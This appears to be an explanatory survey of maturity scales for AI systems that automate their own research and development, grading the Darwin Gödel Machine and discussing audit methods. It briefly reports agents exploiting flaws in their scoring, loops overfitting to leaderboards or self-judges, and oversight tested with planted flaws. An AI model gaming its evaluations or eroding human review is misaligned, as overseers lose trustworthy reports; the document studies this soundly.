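# Maturity levels for AI systems that improve their own research and development

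## What is being graded, and why in stages

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI helps make better AI, which is then more useful for making the next version. The idea was speculative for most of its history. AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results when developing the next model, and they hand over more of that work each year. Several companies and research groups have drawn up scales that divide this handover into ordered stages. None has become standard, and they are hard to compare, largely because they measure different things.

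### The development cycle

A company that builds large AI models works in a cycle. Its researchers choose a problem, such as the current model's trouble following long documents. They design an experiment that might fix it, write the code, and run the training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of text or practice tasks. They evaluate the results, decide what to keep, and eventually deploy a new model, often within the company first. The new model can then help with the next cycle.

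*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research and development between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor running experiments and fix bugs. AI has taken on engineering work first. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was over 90% by November.

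AI has also become better at running experiments towards a fixed target. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models means more than the 52. AI also has a large part in evaluation. Toner and colleagues describe how developers use language models as judges to filter training data and grade answers at a scale no human staff could manage.

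The evidence on designing experiments is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents, meaning models that act over many steps and use tools, worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the question and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

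Anthropic also tried to measure how well models judge what to do next. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and showed various models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's proposal with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. This last figure is more relevant to whether a company could do without its researchers' judgement. At the ends of the cycle, Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the overall direction and make the decisions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model.

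Completing a turn of the cycle is no longer hard in itself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user with a single prompt, to train as large a language model as it could. The AI trained one from scratch without further help, then improved it on request. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, as expected with so little computing power. A turn of the cycle would matter if it produced a system better than its builder.

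### From Good's argument to a disputed term

The reasoning behind RSI is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

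A machine that designs better machines may not set off an explosion, because its gains may tail off if each improvement is harder to find than the last. To get from better machines to an explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly assumed in 2010 that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Economists have preferred to treat this relationship as something to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses growth models to show that Good's explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a necessary input, such as computing power, runs short.

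Ideas about what does the improving also changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, wrote about a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. By 2021 the writer Holden Karnofsky had in mind any system, or collection of systems, that could automate the human activities needed to speed up science. The LessWrong forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls the first idea "hard RSI", in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals, and the second "easy RSI", in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI.

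Companies' current work resembles the easy kind of self-improvement, and "self" is meant loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the word a purely structural meaning, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies it to a whole research system, consisting of the models, the processes that train and test their successors, and possibly the human researchers. On that view, a laboratory can improve itself, and a scale can grade laboratories as well as models.

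Everyone who uses the term RSI means that what models can do feeds back into how models are made, but people disagree about how much feedback is required. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sort the usages into three groups. Some writers count any feedback. Others require feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, in which the yearly percentage increase itself rises. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

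There is a decent case for the any-feedback definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. But the definition is too broad, since most technologies have contributed to their own improvement at some point. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, sets a much stricter standard in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert requires a closed loop in which each round brings a bigger improvement than the one before, with no friction that reduces the effect. Lambert expects plenty of friction because the research that AI can automate is narrow, thousands of similar agents tend to repeat one another's ideas, and people will keep arguing over who gets the computing power.

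As of autumn 2026, whether Anthropic is doing RSI depends on how the term is defined. Claude writes most of the company's code and, by the company's own estimate, leads 26% of its research and development work, meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve. If any feedback is enough, Anthropic is doing RSI and has been for years. It would probably also qualify under OpenAI's usage, which allows that a weaker form of RSI can occur "even while people remain involved" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues). If RSI means full autonomy, Anthropic is not doing it, as the company said in its own essay in June.

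The growth definition gives a less certain answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a composite score of model ability) would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and think it has been rising. Their estimate comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, so it does not measure Anthropic in particular. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. This acceleration does not show what would happen if the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

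Conitzer saw a working group run into this ambiguity at a meeting in October 2026. The group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI, and soon found that it had to define RSI more clearly. One awkward case is an AI that does all the work while people supply hardware and approve each step. These people are formally in the loop but may no longer understand what they are approving.

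### What a level can grade

Maturity levels replace a yes-or-no question with stages on an ordered scale, each defined by requirements that someone can check against evidence. The term comes from software engineering, where assessors use such requirements to rate how an organisation works. For self-improving AI, though, the scale could track at least four different things.

One thing being graded is what the system changes. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 scale, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, begins with programs that alter their own code without getting better, such as some computer viruses. It goes on to systems that improve within a fixed method and ends with systems that improve their own ability to improve.

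A scale can instead grade how independently the system works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, from an ordinary computational tool up to a system that finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. It warns that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. Epoch AI's Automation Levels, the source of the word "leads" in Anthropic's 26% figure, also grade independence.

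Speed is a separate matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes a threshold for it from Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace happen in one year.

A scale can also grade how well people oversee the process. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three ways of validating each improvement: a person reviews every change, an automatic signal does the checking while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or there is no human review. Nearly all the surveyed papers use the second arrangement. Pistillo and colleagues also propose testing whether the review works, by planting deliberate flaws in the agents' output and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

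A system can easily rank high on one of these four and low on another. For example, a search program can adjust a model's settings all night unsupervised without changing its own search method, so it would rank high for independence and low for what it changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots and other embodied systems, therefore records human involvement separately from its levels. This lets a reader compare a highly autonomous system in simulation with a physical robot that people assist, without combining level and human involvement into one number.

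There is no reason to think that more independent systems are better, though the word "maturity" also suggests that higher levels are. Chen and colleagues describe how researchers largely gave up on having models correct their own reasoning unaided and tied the corrections to outside checks, such as running the code, which made the systems less autonomous but more reliable.

Even a scale that measures only one quantity may produce different grades for different tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how autonomously AI worked on each part of the project. The ratings range from level 2, where AI carries out workflows that people have specified, to level 4, where it plans and repeats its own work within human objectives. The paper concludes that autonomy is better described task by task than as a single maturity level. This is a serious objection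 to any scale that gives a whole organisation one grade, and such a scale needs a rule for combining uneven results.

### Why stages, and what makes one useful

The case for stages is that people are handing AI development over to AI gradually and unevenly. Anthropic's account of its history starts in 2021 with people writing code on laptops. Then came chatbots whose snippets they pasted into their editors, then agents that wrote entire files, and by mid-2026 agents that ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "Closing the loop", has no date. AI did not begin to build AI on any single day in this sequence, and there may be no single day on which people stop. Pistillo and colleagues add that some functions are handed over faster than others. By their account, companies have handed over nearly all the execution, are quickly handing over review, and have kept most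 of the decisions. Each transfer also creates pressure for the next, because once the other steps run at machine speed, the remaining human steps slow down the whole process.

Stages might also help with a disagreement that evidence alone has not resolved. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and others expected an early plateau. Both camps could explain away findings that didn't fit their view. For example, one camp would see a bottleneck in what the other considered a software problem that better tools would soon fix. A requirement written in advance is harder to reinterpret afterwards, so it could settle which stage a given laboratory has reached, although it can't be used to predict where AI research is heading.

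Someone other than the scale's author has to be able to check whether a system meets each requirement. A requirement to find "important" scientific problems is hard to check because it doesn't specify who judges importance. Even a precisely defined requirement can be impractical to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, has proposed a milestone called parity (quoted by Cunningham), the point at which removing the AIs from a field would slow it down more than removing all the people. The definition is clear, but no company is going to run the experiment needed to check whether a field has reached that point.

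The evidence must also be able to count against the claim. A swap test, which runs an older and a newer improvement procedure with the same starting point and budget, can come out negative, and so can a test with planted flaws. The share of code that AI writes was informative while it was rising from zero, but above 90% it can barely distinguish one stage from another, and it has never measured the quality of the work.

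Finally, something should follow when a system or company reaches the level, because otherwise the level is only a description. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. But such a consequence also gives a company a reason to conclude that it has not reached the level, and the company usually holds most of the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues note that outsiders currently depend on voluntary and irregular disclosures, in which each company uses its own measures.

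## Scales for what a system can change about itself

Several proposed scales grade a single AI system by which of its own parts it can change. A system that only corrects its answers ranks at the bottom, and one that rewrites its own method of improving ranks at or near the top. This order is roughly the same across the scales, but the placement of real systems varies. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which is well documented, gets quite different grades on different scales.

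### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such a proof for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test in which the system makes a change and measures the result.

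The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the code around it, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. The harness supplies the model's instructions, tools and working routine. The initial harness has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

The program keeps an archive of agents. In each iteration it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few children, though it can pick any agent in the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature. It implements the feature in its own code, as it would any other programming task, and the edited copy becomes a child agent. The child attempts ten tasks from a coding benchmark, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

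SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software issues that people have confirmed are solvable. After 80 iterations, the DGM's best agent solved 50% of them, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. During the run, the agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing exact strings. They also began to retry when a patch was empty, summarise their work when they reached their context limit, and write several patches and choose among them.

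Much of the DGM stayed fixed. The model's weights never changed, and people chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for picking parent agents, testing their children and admitting them to the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left this for later work because of the cost.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the results of the DGM's control experiments, which indicate how much self-editing and the archive each contributed. The best SWE-bench score was 39% when the original agent did all the editing instead of its improved descendants. It was 23% when agents edited themselves but had no archive, so that each built only on the latest version. Both parts helped, but the archive, which the DGM cannot modify, seems to have mattered more than the self-editing.

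### From self-modification to recursion

The oldest of the scales appears in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). The scale's lowest level, self-modification, covers programs that change how their code looks but not the underlying algorithm, as some computer viruses do.

The middle level, weak self-improvement, covers programs that get better within a fixed method. For instance, a genetic algorithm tunes a program's settings by trying variations and keeping those that score best. The easy gains come early and then run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises source code and is then run on its own code. It might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes it would stop improving.

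Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires each new version to be better than the original at producing future versions. Such a system could repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. Adding hardware does not qualify, because a program that buys more memory is no better at improving itself, but designing a faster kind of memory would.

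The DGM easily qualifies as weak self-improvement. The case for placing it higher depends on Zhang, Hu and colleagues' stated assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts virtually all current language-model agents at the weak level and finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one. It also points out that the DGM still depends on external benchmarks and on evaluation criteria that people designed. That dependence is a weaker reason for doubt than it looks, because Yampolskiy's definition concerns whether the improver gets better, regardless of who wrote the test. Yampolskiy also leaves open whether a recursive system must keep some parts of itself unchanged, such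 as its goals or the module that verifies changes. A better reason for doubt is that 80 iterations are too few to show whether the DGM's gains would tail off.

### Who decides what to improve

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others, grades systems in five stages by how much of their own improvement they direct. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first stage carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the second, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. In later stages, it identifies what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the fifth, it persistently refines the methods used to improve AI.

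At every stage, an improvement must outlast the task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which has its own L0 to L5 scale for robots, similarly says that a change becomes the starting point for later behaviour only if the system inherits it.

The DGM fits the second stage best. Its agents choose their own upgrades, but they learn only from the logs of a benchmark that people picked and cannot seek out other experience. According to the paper, progress through the stages is also likely to vary by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering, where the DGM works, and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery.

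*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has another five-level scale, which is modelled on the levels for self-driving cars and defined more exactly. At L1 people make every change. At L2 the system can diagnose faults and suggest changes, but people check and apply them. At L3 it proposes, applies and validates changes by itself, but cannot alter the mechanism it uses to improve. At L4 it can also rewrite that mechanism and keep improving within a bounded domain. At L5 its ability to improve carries over to a broad and changing range of domains.

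The difference between L3 and L4 has a simple formal version. The paper treats an agent system as five parts: a model, a harness, a data system, a trainer and an improvement mechanism, Imp. If xₜ is the state of the whole system at step t, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(xₜ).

An L3 system uses the same mechanism, Imp, at every step. In an L4 system, Imp can also change itself, so step t + 1 may use a different mechanism from step t.

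Applying this to the DGM requires deciding what belongs to its improvement mechanism. The paper divides such a mechanism into four jobs: diagnosing a weakness, proposing changes, evaluating them and integrating the ones that pass. In the DGM, the parent agent diagnoses weaknesses and proposes changes, using code that earlier agents have edited. Fixed code written by people evaluates the changes and determines which agents enter the archive. The DGM can therefore rewrite about half of its improvement mechanism. This puts it at L4 if rewriting half is enough for that level, and at L3 if L4 requires the ability to rewrite the whole mechanism.

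### When the test itself can change

Kaiqi Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 survey *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents*, put changes to the evaluation at the top. Their levels run from L0 to L4, beginning with a system's outputs and ending with the criteria that define success. Each level has matching external audits and controls. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, draw on this scale, in their census of RSI studies, to separate four kinds of change:

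- A task-local correction affects only the current answer or attempt.
- A persistent change alters something the system keeps and uses in later tasks, such as its weights, memory, tools or harness code.
- A structural change alters the improver, the procedure that proposes changes.
- A criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success.

One system can make several of these changes at once. The DGM's edits are persistent because they stay in the archive, and structural because the edited agent proposes and writes the next edits. The DGM makes no criterion changes because its benchmark is fixed.

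When a system changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and a rising curve may only mean that the test got easier. This is a good reason to treat criterion changes as a separate and more serious step. Tencent's *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which announced the survey by Wang and colleagues, gives as its core principle that no update should control the only evidence used to accept it. *Who Improves the Robot?* applies the same idea to robots by having an independent evaluator judge changes to the robot's verifier, which in turn judges changes to the rest of the system.

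The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a related system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference, but its own evolved grader is part of the panel that scores its mathematical prover. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that without this grader the prover only matches a human-engineered baseline, at 4.03 against 4.08. The checks made the evaluators comparable with one another, but the system's scores of its own work were still not independent.

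### Two axes and a ranking of signals

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, use two axes rather than a single ladder. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (which includes changes to the harness), its policy through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The second is how much people check the changes.

The survey also distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended RSI, which also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. The DGM improves its harness using feedback from a benchmark, under human oversight. It counts as bounded because the benchmark is fixed, although its agents rewrite some of the machinery that improves them. The definition does not specify how to classify a system that can change its machinery but not its criteria.

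Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are also incomplete. Both take the objective as given, so neither shows whether the system is still pursuing the right one. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method would occupy three separate cells, with nothing to link them as stages of its development.

The evaluator gets its own category because every self-improvement loop needs a substitute for human judgement. Chen and colleagues rank these substitutes by trustworthiness. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, are the strongest because what they certify is guaranteed to be correct. A model's unaided assessment of its own work is the weakest. Test suites, trained reward models and language-model judges fall in between. According to the survey, researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the evaluator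 is more trustworthy.

The evidence is clearest at the weak end, where models that try to correct their own reasoning unaided sometimes make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Rounds of revision improved fluency, style and terminology, but improved faithfulness to the original less, and less consistently.

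A language-model judge can also mislead a system that trains against it. In a self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, the share of answers that the model's own judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that exactly matched hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families, and even a strict panel of three, accepted many of the same errors, so checking answers with another model may help little.

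The original Gödel machine relied on proof, the strongest signal, and nobody could make it work at scale. The DGM is practical because it uses tests instead, though these show only that a program handles the cases they cover. Its gains carried over unevenly to other benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, not much above the first agent's 20%.

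Even with a better signal, people would still need to set research directions. Chen and colleagues split that job into judging whether a result is good and choosing what is worth evaluating, and the ranking covers only the judging.

### Four criteria instead of levels

Li and colleagues use four criteria, rather than levels, for what they call recursive self-design. There must be a target AI system whose design can be inspected and modified. An AI-driven process must propose the changes. Feedback from an external task must influence which changes are kept. Later rounds must be able to start from the versions that were kept.

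The criteria are meant to exclude ordinary tuning, in which a fixed search process adjusts a system within a space of designs that people defined in advance. Recursive self-design changes how the system represents and approaches later tasks. Li and colleagues would count a new retry limit as weak evidence of recursive self-design, and a new editing tool or a new way of ranking patches as stronger evidence.

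They compare four systems using published results, without new runs. The DGM fully meets all four criteria. STOP, a program that improves the code it uses to improve other code, meets some only partly. Gödel Agent, which changes its own logic while running, also meets some only partly. ShinkaEvolve does worst because it evolves other programs and mostly leaves its own improvement mechanism unchanged.

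These grades are not entirely consistent. Li and colleagues grade STOP as only "partial" on the first criterion because its model's weights are fixed, but they give the DGM full marks even though its weights are fixed too. Since they also say that a system need not rewrite its weights to qualify, the lower grade for STOP is hard to justify.

### Where the scales disagree

The table shows what each scheme rewards and where the DGM falls on it. Some of the grades come from the sources, and others follow from applying the sources' definitions.

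| Scheme | What earns a higher grade | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Getting better at producing the next version | Weak self-improvement; strong only if better coders are also better improvers |
| *The Last AI Built by Humans* | Directing more of one's own improvement | About stage 2 of 5 |
| *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* | Being able to rewrite the improvement mechanism | L3 or L4 of 5 |
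| Wang and colleagues | Changing deeper parts, up to the criteria for success | Changes its harness and improver, but not the criteria |
| Chen and colleagues | No single order; two axes | Improves its harness, with people overseeing; bounded |
| Li and colleagues | Meeting four criteria | Meets all four in full |

Most of the disagreement comes from how each scheme defines the improver. If the improver is whatever proposes changes, it is the DGM's parent agent, which changes. If the improver also includes the rules for picking parents and keeping children, a large part of it is fixed.

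The same ambiguity can reverse the ranking of two systems. Li and colleagues rate the DGM above Gödel Agent, partly because the DGM keeps an archive of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) treats Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, as going further than the DGM, because their procedure for modifying the agent can itself be modified. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they use different criteria.

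A list of the parts a system can and cannot change would avoid much of this. Li and colleagues provide one for the DGM alongside their grades. The list is more informative than any of the grades, and someone with access to the code could check it line by line.

### Hardware, testing and the missing last step

Some critics object to the idea of a scale that ends in self-improving AI. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that it is "nonsense" to expect AI to start generating better and better AIs by itself. He points out that computer systems have refined their own performance for decades through evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. To improve recursively, a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in real-world settings.

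*The Last AI Built by Humans* acknowledges that systems that build their own successors could need enormous amounts of computing power, and human supervision to confirm that each round brought a real gain. Building successors would be pointless if making and testing them cost more than they were worth. The paper also calls for safeguards, including verified environments for testing updates before deployment, and it gives no timetable.

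The scales already account for Bentley's fair point about decades-old systems, since Yampolskiy uses evolutionary computation as an example of the weak level. The hardware requirement seems too strict for anything below the top of a scale, because the DGM gained 30 percentage points without even changing its model. Yampolskiy also expects hardware mainly to speed a system up, and thinks a system needs new algorithms to get better at improving. Hardware matters more for how long improvement can continue, since physical limits on computation apply to any program.

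The demand for testing is harder to meet. Live Science describes A-Evolve-Training as an example of a limited form of RSI. The system modestly raised a language model's benchmark performance over four rounds by trying different training techniques. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that it used a public leaderboard inside its loop, and that its development score reached record highs without improving the external target. The system's creators do not interpret the result as evidence of RSI.

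Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, has a different doubt. The paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. This objection applies more to the paper's title than to its stages, which exist because the handover is gradual. But it does show a weakness in the fifth stage, which requires a system to refine its improvement methods persistently, because it is hard to say how many rounds would be enough.

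### An editable improver may be no better

Every scale that awards a level for being able to change the improver has a more basic problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one. An agent can rewrite its improvement code and make it worse.

This happened often in the DGM. Only 51.3% of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing, so nearly half of the self-edits produced an agent that could not have continued the process. Good ideas did not guarantee good results either, since two agents that both set out to add finer-grained editing scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

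Some evidence suggests that the DGM's improver got better. When the original agent did all the editing, only 32.5% of its children could still edit code, and the best final score was 11 points lower than in the full run. But the two runs also produced different agents, so the later improvers in the full run may have done well because they had better code to work on, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

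Other work suggests that better coders may not be better improvers. A self-modifying coding agent's benchmark score doesn't always predict how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. Results also depended on the model in STOP, whose self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or with Mixtral.

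*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) states the distinction formally. Let L₀ be a starting system, P a procedure for improving it, and J the score of whatever results. A new procedure P′ is better than P only if

J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)),

with the same starting system, resources and evaluation on both sides. For recursion the paper requires more. An improver that has already gained new knowledge must revise itself and beat its previous version, and it must do better with that knowledge than when the experimenters withhold it. A revision that changes nothing therefore fails.

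*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* grades the evidence for each claim of self-improvement on four levels: adaptation within one task (L0), a lasting gain in capability (L1), a revised improvement process that later rounds inherit (L2), and a verified gain in the improver (L3). The scale was designed for robots but also makes sense for software. The DGM's published results support L2 because later agents inherit edits to the code that does the editing. The results don't support L3 because the experiments did not include a swap test.

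## Testing whether the improvement process has itself improved

Most self-improvement research, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, shows that a system improved but not that the process improving it became more effective. A final score can rise because the search ran for a long time or because the starting system was easy to improve, even if the improvement process is no better than before.

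Chen, Zhu and Zheng built their October 2026 census of RSI studies around this problem. They separate claims about the final system (product claims) from claims about how the improvement process behaves (process claims). They also separate two uses of a score. The development signal is the score or judgement that the loop uses to decide which changes to keep. An audit tests the claimed improvement on held-out tasks, which nobody used to choose changes, checkpoints or settings, and uses a grader that does not share the development judge's errors.

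### Five claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that a study might make, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that does not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Product gain: the final system is better than the initial one | An audit of both systems with equal evaluation budgets | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes; held-out tasks scored by a judge that shares the development judge's errors |
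| Accumulation: performance rises across rounds | An audit of the system kept after each round, on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each round; an audit only at the end |
| Repeatability: the loop produces gains when someone runs it again | At least two independent runs of the whole loop, with audits and the variation between runs | Repeated evaluation of one evolved system |
| Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test, in which both improvers start from the same system with the same budget | A better final product; a longer run; the ability to edit the improver |
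| Compounding: the improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests that show growing gains over a stated period, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few successful rounds |

A loop can satisfy a later claim without satisfying every earlier one. It can produce a reliable gain by the end of every run without improving in every round, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if the run that produced it stalled. A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims. Many useful systems work this way, and their creators don't need a swap test as long as they claim only a better product.

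Even a claim that the product has improved needs to be tied to specific tasks, because an agent can get better at some and worse at others. *RSI-Env* (2026) describes an agent that was free to improve itself towards a general goal, such as better knowledge, without seeing benchmark scores. When the goal was better knowledge, the agent's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 82% to 88%, but its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%.

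A test of whether the loop caused the improvement should also give the original system as much computing power as the loop used, because sampling many answers from that system and keeping the best one can raise its score too.

### How useless changes can look like progress

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when nothing has improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate the size of this effect for what they call a null loop.

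Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which affects true performance. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The loop keeps a change whenever its score beats the best score so far.

The first change has an even chance of beating the starting system's score. The second has to be the highest of three scores, so its chance is 1/3, and the chance for the 99th is 1/100. If n is the number of systems scored, including the starting one, then

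expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 100 this comes to about 4.2. The final system has the highest score out of 100 equally good systems. If the errors are normally distributed, that score will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the apparent gain is about 5 points, but an audit on new tasks would on average find no gain.

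The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. It also assumes that the audit's own error averages zero for any system the loop might select, and that development and audit scores are on the same scale. Real loops usually test every candidate on the same tasks, which makes the errors similar. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. The null loop is therefore a reference point, and a real loop's false gain could be smaller or larger. The false gain depends on the number of candidates scored, however many rounds they are spread over.

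The effect appeared when Athanor, a system that runs experiments on training language models, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of the better studies of self-improvement, describes AIDE², which the company Weco AI built. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent then works on AI research tasks within a fixed budget, and its solutions are graded on hidden data. The loop keeps a rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far. In an eight-day run, it kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

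Srikanth and colleagues present the seven rewrites as evidence of a sustained trend, but the count is weak evidence. Two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites, so the average across the three runs is 4.3. A null loop with 99 proposals would keep about 4.2, though the comparison is rough because crashed proposals received no grade. By the same arithmetic, a random error of about 0.03 in the grades would be enough to produce the whole rise.

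Four benchmarks that played no part in the run provide stronger evidence than the rising curve. The final agent did better than the starting agent on all of them, and matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One benchmark involved weather forecasting, which was absent from the tasks used for selection. On a separate set of programming tasks, the final agent exploited flaws in its scoring in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent. These audit results give AIDE² good evidence for a product gain.

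### Stricter rules for accepting a change

An audit at the end reveals a false gain, but a stricter acceptance rule can prevent many of the false steps along the way. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose one such rule, REUSE, for loops that must test every candidate on the same fixed set of tasks.

They identify three ways in which such a loop can promote a change that is not an improvement. It may pick the candidate that got luckiest within a round. It may run so many tests that one eventually gives a false positive. It may also fit later candidates to the test set, because earlier results on that set influenced what the proposer tried next. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two problems, but they assume that candidates are independent of the test data, which is not true in the third case.

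REUSE deals with the third problem by telling the proposer which candidate, if any, was promoted, but withholding all test set scores. Later candidates can then depend on the test set only through the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite. REUSE divides one overall error limit among all the comparisons that could arise under any of these lists.

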